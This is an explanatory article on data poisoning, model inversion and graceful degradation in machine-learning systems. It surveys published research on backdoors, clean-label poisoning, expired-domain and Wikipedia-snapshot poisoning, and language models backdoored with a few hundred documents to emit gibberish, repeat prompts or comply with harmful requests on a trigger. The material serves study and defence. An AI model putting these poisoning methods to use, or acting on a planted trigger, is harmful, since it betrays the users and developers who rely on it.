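# Data poisoning, model inversion and graceful degradation in machine-learning systems

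## The two attacks and what gradual failure means

Data poisoning and model inversion are attacks on machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In data poisoning, an attacker changes or adds training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In model inversion, an attacker uses a finished model to reconstruct features or representative examples of its training data. Graceful degradation is an older idea from fault-tolerant computing. A system degrades gracefully if its performance or safety declines gradually as a fault or attack grows stronger, and if its essential functions last longest. Engineers have long designed ordinary control systems to degrade gracefully, but doing the same for a machine-learning system under deliberate attack is harder, largely because of how training works.

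### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Take a spam filter. Its training examples are emails, each with a label, "spam" or "legitimate". The filter starts with arbitrary parameters and guesses badly. A loss function scores each guess: close to zero for a confident correct guess, large for a confident wrong one. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss small:

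L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, xᵢ is one of the n examples, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction and ℓ is the loss on that example.

The search uses the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The training program moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the length of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually with a small random batch of examples each time. Because the loss is an average over examples, the gradient is too, so every example contributes to how the parameters change. The procedure does not check who supplied an example or whether its label is correct.

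The spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Most classifiers give every category a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. A score of 0.98 for "spam" does not guarantee that 98% of emails with that score are spam. Models also tend to be more confident on examples they trained on than on new ones, and attackers can exploit that difference to learn about the training data.

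A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far. It writes by choosing a token, appending it and repeating the process. During training, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. That token serves as the label, so ordinary text needs no manual labeling.

Developers train language models in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, describes these stages for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Pretraining comes first and uses an enormous amount of raw, low-quality internet text. The taxonomy cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training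 on a much smaller and better dataset, in this case example answers to user requests. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, stress that a pretrained foundation model is the base for many different applications. This saves a great deal of work, but a flaw from pretraining can carry over into products whose developers never saw the original data.

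### Where the attacks act

A poisoning attack tampers with training data. For a language model, this can happen at any of the stages above, because nobody can read 11 trillion tokens, and the smaller datasets for fine-tuning and preference training often come from many contributors the developer does not know.

Inversion uses the outputs of a trained model. Training adjusts a model's parameters while the data stay fixed. A typical inversion attack on a classifier instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts an input, step by step, until the model's confidence in a chosen category is high. If the categories are people, the input may come to resemble a recognisable face. Vassilev and colleagues note that this produces images similar to those in the training set, not the training records themselves.

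Two related attacks also take information out of a model. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, which can be damaging on its own if the data come from a source such as a study of patients with a rare disease. Training-data extraction means getting a generative model to reproduce records from its training data.

Security engineers sort such harms by the property the attacker breaks. Integrity means a system does what its owner intends, availability means people can use it when they need it, and confidentiality means restricted information stays restricted. Poisoning harms integrity or availability. In an early attack on availability, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then flagged so much legitimate mail that it was no longer useful. An attack on integrity can be much harder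 to notice. The attacker may plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A spam filter with a backdoor would sort other mail correctly but let through any message containing the trigger.

Inversion harms confidentiality. The NIST taxonomy lists it under "privacy" because researchers have tended to use that word for leaks about both the training data and the model's design and parameters.

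*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by direction. Poisoning runs from data to model, while inversion, membership inference and extraction run from model to data. The paper also collects evidence that the two directions interact. In some experiments poisoning made a model more vulnerable to membership inference, while in another a backdoor made the model harder to copy through queries. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a weakness to attacks in one direction has no effect on attacks in the other.

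Poisoning changes a model's parameters before anyone uses it, whereas prompt injection leaves the parameters alone and puts hostile instructions into text that the model reads in use. Researchers do not always separate attacks this way. Wang and Luan put jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety restrictions, in the same data-to-model class as poisoning, while the NIST taxonomy classifies them as attacks on a deployed model. NIST's distinction is more useful for studying degradation and recovery, because a jailbreak normally affects only the conversation in which it occurs, but the effects of poisoning stay in the parameters until someone repairs or retrains the model.

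### What an attacker knows and controls

The results of a poisoning or inversion experiment mean little unless the paper states what the attacker knew and could control. The NIST taxonomy treats knowledge and control separately.

It classifies attackers by what they know, distinguishing white-box attackers, who know the whole system including its training data and architecture, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attackers know part of the system, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the data. Much of the research literature uses the terms more narrowly, with "white-box" meaning access to the model's parameters and "black-box" meaning access only to its answers.

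Vassilev and colleagues justify the strong assumption of full knowledge as a test against the worst case. Their white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker tailors to the defence in place. They call black-box attacks the most practical kind, which is fair for a model behind a paid interface but less so for one whose developer has released the parameters for download, since anyone can then work with them directly.

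Control matters more for poisoning. The basic requirement is some influence over the training data. For a backdoor, the attacker must also place the trigger in a later input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. Some attackers can supply examples but cannot choose the labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence service, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then label it. Other attackers directly control the model's parameters or the source code of the training program.

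An inversion attack can work with query access alone, although access to the parameters gives the attacker more information. For generative models, the taxonomy adds control over resources, meaning the documents or web pages that a model will read while running. Prompt injection often relies on this control and requires no access to training.

### Graceful degradation in fault-tolerant computing

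The computing-dictionary entry *fail-soft* describes a system that continues to provide a reduced level of service after a single fault, and calls this state graceful degradation. TechTarget's *graceful degradation* gives the example of a house with a backup generator that keeps the most important appliances running during a power cut. Fault tolerance in the strict sense is a higher standard, because a spare part must take over without the user noticing.

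Charles Shelton and Philip Koopman, in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, tried to quantify this idea. In their model, each component either works or has failed, and the system's utility is the benefit its users get from it. The system degrades gracefully if failures reduce that utility gradually. With n components, there are 2ⁿ combinations of working and failed parts. Shelton and Koopman count the combinations that still leave some utility, take the base-2 logarithm of that count and divide by n. The result is 0 if any single failure makes the system useless, and 1 if the system keeps some utility whatever fails.

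Their example is a lift. If the dispatcher (the software that decides which floor to visit next) fails, the lift falls back on stopping at every floor, which is slow and annoying but still carries people. There is no such fallback if the brakes or the door motor fail.

The lift also shows a weakness in the score, which can be fairly high even when a system is easy to sabotage. By Shelton and Koopman's counting rules, the control system for a seven-floor building has 91 components, and the formula gives it about 0.83. Yet losing any one of twelve of those components takes the utility to zero. If all parts are equally likely to fail, as the model assumes, the first random failure disables the lift about 13% of the time, but a saboteur who knows the design and can choose the part will disable it every time.

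Shelton and Koopman also assume that a failed part stops sending data, so that the rest of the system can detect the loss and fall back. They explicitly exclude parts that keep sending data in the right format but with the wrong content. A poisoned model behaves this way, returning a well-formed answer with a confidence score, so no missing signal triggers the fallback. Inversion fits the assumption even less well, because the model under attack has not failed and is answering queries as its designers intended.

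### The degradation curve

A degradation curve, which plots harm or lost accuracy against the attacker's effort, is a more informative description of an attack on a machine-learning system. Effort may be the number of training examples the attacker controls in poisoning, or the number of queries in inversion.

Imagine two spam filters, A and B. Both sort 95% of emails correctly when the training data are clean, and 55% under full attack, when an attacker controls a tenth of the training emails. Under weaker attacks, they behave as follows.

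| Share of training emails under the attacker's control | Accuracy of filter A | Accuracy of filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 2% | 87% | 95% |
| 4% | 79% | 95% |
| 6% | 71% | 55% |
| 8% | 63% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 55% |

An evaluation that reports only accuracy on clean data and under full attack cannot distinguish the two filters. Their average accuracy over all six attack strengths is also the same, at 75%. An average does not show how suddenly accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. The largest drop between neighbouring rows does show this, and it is 8 percentage points for A and 40 for B.

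That difference matters to whoever runs the filter. Suppose the operator investigates whenever accuracy falls by five points. With filter A, the investigation starts when the attacker has reached 2% of the data, while most of the accuracy is still there. Filter B triggers no investigation at 4%, and by 6% it is little better than chance. At 4%, however, A has already lost 16 points while B has lost none, so an operator who could reliably hold attackers below that level should prefer B. A gradual decline is worth having when nobody knows how strong the attack will be.

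Accuracy is also an average over inputs, so it can hide backdoors. If one email in 10,000 contains the trigger and the filter misjudges all of them, overall accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point. Poisoning aimed at availability usually shows up in standard performance metrics, as Vassilev and colleagues note, but a backdoor may not. For a backdoor, the vertical axis has to be the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended, because ordinary accuracy can stay flat while that rate climbs to 100%.

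Any measured curve also depends on the attacks the evaluators thought to try, and a cleverer attacker may do the same harm with less effort. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy describes a lack of reliable benchmarks for judging defences. Mathematics can establish parts of a curve in advance. A certified defence includes a proof that a prediction cannot change while the attack stays below a stated size, and differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the outcome of training.

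An operator can take a poisoned filter offline, retrain it and restore its accuracy, but nobody can take back a face or a medical detail that an attacker has already reconstructed through model inversion. A slow leak therefore helps the defender only if someone notices it and stops it early.

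## How poisoned examples change what a model learns

Attackers poison training data with three aims. The crudest is to lower a model's overall accuracy, as in the early attack that made a spam filter useless. A targeted attack causes an error on one chosen input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants a luggage-screening system to pass one particular bag as safe. This attacker wants the system to work perfectly on all other luggage so that nobody has a reason to investigate. A backdoor causes errors on any input that carries the attacker's trigger.

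In a targeted attack, the attacker has to know the exact input in advance but doesn't need to alter it. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the inputs later but has to add the trigger to them. In images, the trigger is often a small patch. In text, it can be a particular word, a whole sentence or a style of writing, according to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*.

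### A classifier small enough to poison by hand

A simple classifier might sort single numbers into class A or class B. Training computes the average of each class's examples, and the classifier then assigns each new number to the class whose average is nearer. If there are ten A examples with an average of 2, and the B examples average 8, the boundary is halfway between, at 5.

An attacker now adds two examples at 20 with the label A. There are now twelve A examples, and their sum has risen from 20 to 60, so A's average rises to 5 and the boundary moves to 6.5. Inputs between 5 and 6.5, such as 6, used to come out as B and now come out as A. All other inputs get the same answer as before.

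The poisoned examples moved the boundary, but the finished classifier still doesn't assign them to the class they were labelled with. Both are at 20, which is nearer to 8 than to 5, so it assigns them to B.

The harm depends on how many genuine B inputs lie between 5 and 6.5. If a third of them do, the attacker has badly damaged the classifier's accuracy. If hardly any do, accuracy barely changes, but an attacker who only cared about the input 6 has succeeded completely.

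Adding more points at 20 moves the boundary further, but by less each time. It reaches about 7.1 with three points and 7.6 with four. With five, both averages are 8, so every input is a tie. With six, A's average is higher than B's and the classes switch sides, so the classifier assigns everything below about 8.4 to B, including typical A inputs around 2.

### An optimisation inside another optimisation

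Researchers write the attacker's problem in two levels. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisoned examples and J a score for how well the attack has worked:

choose P to maximise J(θ\*(P)), where θ\*(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

The inner level is ordinary training on all the data, including the poison, and produces the victim's parameters θ\*(P). At the outer level, the attacker picks P to make J high for those parameters. If the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, J is the model's average loss on clean inputs. For a targeted attack on an input t, J is −ℓ(f_θ(t), y′), where y′ is the attacker's chosen wrong label, so J is high when the model confidently gives that label. For a backdoor, J is high when the model gives the attacker's label on inputs with the trigger and the correct label on inputs without it.

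Both levels can be solved by hand for the small classifier. Suppose the attacker may add only one point x, again labeled A, and wants the model to classify the input 6 as A. After training, the average for A is (20 + x)/11, so the boundary is at 4 + (20 + x)/22. Raising x by one moves the boundary by 1/22, and x must be above 24 to move it past 6.

A neural network has no such formula. It passes an input through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers, and the last layer picks the category. The poisoned examples affect the attacker's score only through the parameters at the end of training, so testing one candidate set of poison means training a network. Improving the candidate by gradient steps takes even more computation, because the attacker has to trace back through every step of training to find how a small change in each poisoned pixel would alter the final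 parameters. Geiping and colleagues call this direct approach intractable for deep networks. The attacker also can't predict the victim's random starting parameters or the random batches in which the victim's network receives the data. The attacks that work on neural networks either replace the inner problem with one that takes less computation or avoid it.

### One bad example among a hundred

The inner problem is manageable for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the examples at or inside the margin determine where the boundary goes. If one of them moves slightly, the boundary shifts smoothly, and a formula gives the shift.

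Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used that formula to build an attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They copied an example from the class under attack and flipped the copy's label. They then calculated which way to move the copy to raise the loss on a separate validation set fastest, moved it a short step that way and solved for the new boundary. They repeated these three steps until the loss barely increased.

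The researchers tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) with 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding one poisoned image raised the classification error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Most of the damage came from the changes to the image itself, since flipping the label alone did much less. The optimised images look like blends of the two digits, with the lower part of the 7 straightened to resemble a 1. Averaged over many runs, the error grew steadily as the share of poisoned images increased.

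A hundred images is a very small training set, and the results varied a lot between runs. The attacker in these experiments also knew every training example, which Biggio and colleagues concede is generally unrealistic. They defend this assumption as a worst case and suggest that a real attacker could collect a substitute dataset from the same source.

### BadNets and the clean test

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) avoids the two-level problem by assuming a more powerful attacker, who runs the training because the victim has outsourced it to a cloud service or downloads a ready-made model. This attacker can choose the labels and so doesn't need to optimise any pixels. The attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies, changes their labels and trains the network on the originals and copies together.

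Gu and colleagues first experimented with handwritten digits, using a trigger of one or a few bright pixels in a corner that is dark in every normal image. An honestly trained network was 99.5% accurate. They trained a backdoored network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while at least 99.91% of the images with the trigger were classified as the digit the attacker wanted. The attack worked when a tenth of the training images were poisoned, a large share by the standards of later work.

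The researchers then tested the attack on US traffic signs, using 8,612 photographs and three kinds of sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

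A buyer who tested any of these networks on clean images would have seen little or nothing wrong. To see how this is possible, suppose every input to the small classifier now has a second number, which is 0 in all normal data. The A examples average (2, 0) and the B examples average (8, 0). The attacker adds two examples at (8, 12) with the label A, so the first number is typical of class B and the 12 is the trigger. A's average moves to (3, 2). For normal inputs, the boundary on the first number shifts from 5 to 5.1, which almost no test would detect. For inputs whose second number is 12, the boundary is at 9.9, so an ordinary B input of 8 is classified as A once the attacker adds the trigger.

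Much the same happens in a large network. Clean data contain no examples with the trigger, so the correct labels and the attacker's labels rarely conflict, and training can satisfy both. In one of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons (the individual units of a layer) that became active only when the sticker was in the picture. These neurons have almost no influence on the network's answers on a clean test set, so a better score on that test can't be used to detect them.

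In the traffic-sign experiment, the network trained on unpoisoned data averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs, and the backdoored networks averaged between 87.1% and 90.2%. But when one of the stickers was used as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and most of that drop didn't show in the average. A buyer who checked each category separately and compared the results with those of an unpoisoned model would have had grounds for suspicion. Most buyers couldn't make that comparison, because they buy a model when they don't have one of their own.

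The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. It then scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of an unpoisoned network retrained the same way. On signs with the sticker, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the unpoisoned network. To reach the paper's headline 25-point drop, the attacker had to amplify the trigger neurons twentyfold before handing the network over, which lowered clean accuracy to 68.3% and made the backdoor easier to notice.

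### Poison with correct labels

BadNets depends on wrong labels, so a person checking the data could spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. In the number classifier, a reviewer would likewise notice the points at 20 and move them to class B. A clean-label attack, in which every label is correct, gets past that check. The attacker also needs no access to the labelling, and can leave the images on the web for someone to collect.

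Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited the difference between what a person sees and what the last layer of a network receives. People judge the pixels. The last layer works with a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers have computed from the pixels. An attacker can therefore look for an image x that minimises

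‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f computes the features, t is the target image and b is an ordinary image from the class into which the attacker wants t to fall. The second term keeps x looking like b, so a reviewer gives it b's label. The first pulls its features towards those of the target. If b is a dog and t is a fish, the training set gains a picture that everybody would call a dog and that the last layer can hardly tell from this particular fish. To classify it correctly as a dog, training has to move the boundary, and the fish ends up on the dog side too.

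The method works very well when the victim uses transfer learning, keeping the early layers of an existing network unchanged and training only the last one. Shafahi and colleagues tested it on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding one poisoned image to the training data each time, and every attack succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

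The researchers explain that their setup favored the attack. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. A layer with fewer weights might have failed to fit the poisoned picture's label and still classified the fish correctly.

A single poisoned image fails when all the layers train, because training corrects the flaw that the attack relies on. The flaw is that the early layers give two very different pictures nearly the same features. After training, the poisoned image's features are back among those of the other dogs, and the fish's features remain among those of other fish. The decision boundary hardly moved in this case, whereas it turned by 23 degrees on average in the dog-and-fish experiments.

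To overcome this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The attack made a small network mistake a bird for a dog in about 60% of attempts. The success rate rose with the number of poisoned images. When the targets were aeroplanes, it was 53% for randomly chosen images and 70% for the 50 that the network had been least confident about. The network had already finished training on clean data, so the experiment did not show whether the attack could work on a network trained from scratch.

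### Steering the gradient

For a while many researchers doubted that such attacks would work on neural networks. *MetaPoison* (2020) quotes an earlier study's conclusion that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms, then presents the first successful attack with correct labels on networks trained from scratch. It approximates the poison's effect on training by looking ahead only a couple of steps instead of following the whole run, and it averages over many networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues calculate that with 24 networks this takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs (passes through the training data), whereas a victim might train for 200.

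Geiping and colleagues found a much cheaper substitute. If attackers could insert the target image into the training data with the wrong label, the job would be easy, because training would follow the gradient of that example and learn the error. They cannot do so without a reviewer noticing. But they can alter other, correctly labelled images so that the gradients of those images add up to a push in the same direction. The attack minimises

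1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where g_target is the gradient that the mislabelled target would have produced and g_poison is the sum of the gradients of the altered images. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, usually 8 or 16 on a scale of 255. The attacker needs just one trained network to calculate all this, and never has to simulate the victim's training.

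There is also a short mathematical argument that the attack should work. If the two gradients keep pointing in broadly the same direction and the training steps are small enough, each step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's. The first condition is not guaranteed, because the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of parameters, while the victim's network goes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues could not prove that the alignment carries over, but they measured it and found that it stayed positive, on average, throughout training in a poisoned network and turned negative after the early phase in a clean one.

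In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories with 50,000 training images, altering 1% of those images let the attack succeed 90% of the time on an 18-layer network trained from scratch. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time, and the feature method of Shafahi and colleagues about 1%. Many developers randomly crop and mirror their training images, which lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% in one comparison. The rate rose back to about 91% when the attacker applied the same random changes while preparing the poison.

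The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Altering one image in 2,000 was enough for it to succeed 80% of the time. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. In a trial against Google's commercial training service, whose network the attackers could not see, the wrong label became the top answer in only one run out of five, although it was among the top five answers every time.

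### How well the attacks travel

That gap between the laboratory network and the commercial one is typical. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four published attacks under their original conditions and got success rates between 69% and 92%. Then they changed one condition at a time. With a more common training algorithm and random cropping and mirroring, the feature attack of Shafahi and colleagues dropped from 92% to 51%. The related convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, dropped from 88% to 19%. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, had designed it to work on networks that the attacker does not know. Just mirroring the target image reduced the feature attack's success rate to 7%, which suggests that the attack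 would be unreliable when a camera photographs a real object.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks under the same conditions, with correct labels and no pixel changed by more than 8 out of 255. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10. Bullseye polytope is a later variant of the convex polytope attack, and the two backdoor attacks hide the trigger in correctly labelled images.

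| Attack | Only last layer trains, attacker knows the network | Only last layer trains, attacker does not know it | Whole network trains from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

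The last column averages over three network designs, only one of which the attacker had. In Geiping and colleagues' own version of this test, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on the design it was prepared for and 8% on the least similar one. Preparing the poison on all three designs raised the 8% to 35%, so an attacker can recover much of the loss. The ranking of attacks also changes with the image set. On a different set, bullseye polytope beat gradient matching by 44% to 32% when models were trained from scratch.

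The low numbers apply to attackers who can only make small changes to correctly labelled images. The attacker in *BadNets* chose the labels and ran the training, so these numbers are not evidence that the networks in that paper are safe.

The benchmark also raises a problem for drawing degradation curves. Most papers measure the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues held that percentage at 1% while changing the size of the dataset, and success rates varied with no consistent trend. A curve measured on 50,000 images may therefore be of little use to an operator with five million. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found uneven results in language models, where success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size.

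Even on one dataset and one network, the success rate of a poisoning attack can vary widely with the target picture and the intended wrong label. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching against 100 pictures of aeroplanes, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels and repeating every attack eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 picture-label combinations succeeded every time, and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

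Much of the variation in attack success can be predicted without running an attack. Xu and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on clean data and recorded how often each test picture was classified correctly during training. Attacks on pictures that the networks had classified inconsistently succeeded about 94% of the time on average. For pictures classified correctly almost throughout, the average fell as low as 47% for some of the wrong labels. These figures assume an attacker who knows the training data and the network design, so they are closer to an upper limit than to the rates to expect in practice.

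Xu and colleagues want evaluations to concentrate on the hardest targets, because an attack that only works on easy ones is weaker than its average success rate suggests. That makes sense if the attacker needs one particular bag to get through, but less sense if any of a hundred bags would do, because the attacker can also train clean networks, rank the bags in the same way and pick the easiest.

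## How poison enters training data and how little a language model needs

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. Earlier research had largely ignored how a real attacker would get it in from outside. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, suggest that this gap may explain why they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. For language models, the amount of poison needed also matters, because one per cent of an 11-trillion-token training set is 110 billion tokens, far more text than an outsider could plausibly publish.

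### Routes into a deployed system

Anyone can publish a web page, edit an encyclopedia or leave a comment, and a crawler (a program that downloads pages in bulk) may collect the text for pretraining. An attacker usually can't tell which pages a developer will keep.

Fine-tuning data are better guarded than web data. An attacker could become a paid or volunteer contributor, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check these datasets by hand. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also mention in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers could infiltrate contractors, and add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of web poisoning.

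User feedback is a third route. If a developer trains a reward model on users' preferences between answers, users can teach it to reward the wrong behaviour by submitting dishonest preferences. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers planted backdoors this way.

The last route bypasses training. Many chatbots search the web or a private document store before answering, and a false document in the search results can produce false answers until somebody deletes the document. To the user, these answers may look the same as those from a poisoned model, and people often confuse the two problems in public discussion.

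### Expired domains and encyclopedia snapshots

Collections of captioned images are often too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Whoever owns an address at the time of download decides which image the user receives. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and then anyone can buy them. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

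They found expired domains in all ten of the datasets they first examined. In LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on such domains. An attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. Older datasets tended to be more vulnerable, but an attacker with $1,000 could have taken control of 0.1% of the images in COYO-700M on the day it was released, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

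To test whether so little control was enough for an attack, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. They couldn't change the captions, so they picked images whose captions already suited the attack. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. In a second experiment, the attack made an image-safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

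The researchers also bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then looked for signs of earlier attacks by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and found only one, whose new owner was showing advertisements.

Carlini and colleagues' second attack uses Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but many training sets come from periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. A snapshot keeps any bad edit that is live when the software copies the page. The software copied pages in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach an article and edit that article shortly before. Carlini and colleagues calculated that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For other languages, the figure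 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they concede that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

Both attacks have fairly simple remedies. Maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes at all. The maintainers of six of the datasets did this after the researchers contacted them. Harmless changes also break the match, however. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the original hash, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Wikipedia could hold back each snapshot for a day and apply corrections made in the meantime, which would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50% to 90%. Neither remedy suits a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no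 editor checking the changes.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Whether an attacker can place enough poison depends on how much the attack needs. Researchers studying language models used to express that amount as a share of the training data, which implied that larger models were safer because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test this assumption.

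The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In each setting, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each run with three random seeds.

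The backdoor was harmless, meant only to make the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They used perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 100 means that, on average, each token was as hard to guess as one of 100 equally likely options. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

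The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed the same share of the training set for both models, poisoning the largest would have taken more than 5,400 documents.

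A degradation curve for this attack should therefore have the number of poisoned documents on its horizontal axis. As a percentage of the training data, the same 250 documents would look more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, although they did about as much harm to both. The curve is steep, since the attack goes from failing to succeeding somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but three doses are too few to tell whether there is a sudden jump.

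Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, though the attack needed somewhat more of them when many arrived in the same batch. The researchers suspect that the number of training steps containing poison matters, which would favour an attacker whose documents are thinly scattered.

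They then continued training on clean data alone, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training, even though the attack had worked almost perfectly in every case when that training ended. A high success rate right after poisoning therefore does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 harmless ones or 100,000. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

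Souly and colleagues acknowledge important limits to their pretraining result. They did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They also tested only simple behaviours, and harmful actions by an AI agent may need more data. Their paper shows that 250 documents can make a pretrained model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but it does not show a successful attack on a finished product.

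### What survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues had already tested whether poisoning survives later training, using a much larger share of poison. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples and applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The attacker knew nothing about these later stages.

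They tried four attacks. One was the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues later reused. Another made the model repeat its prompt when the trigger appeared, which could expose private instructions. A third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The last had no trigger and trained the model to favour one product over another, or to state a false claim as fact.

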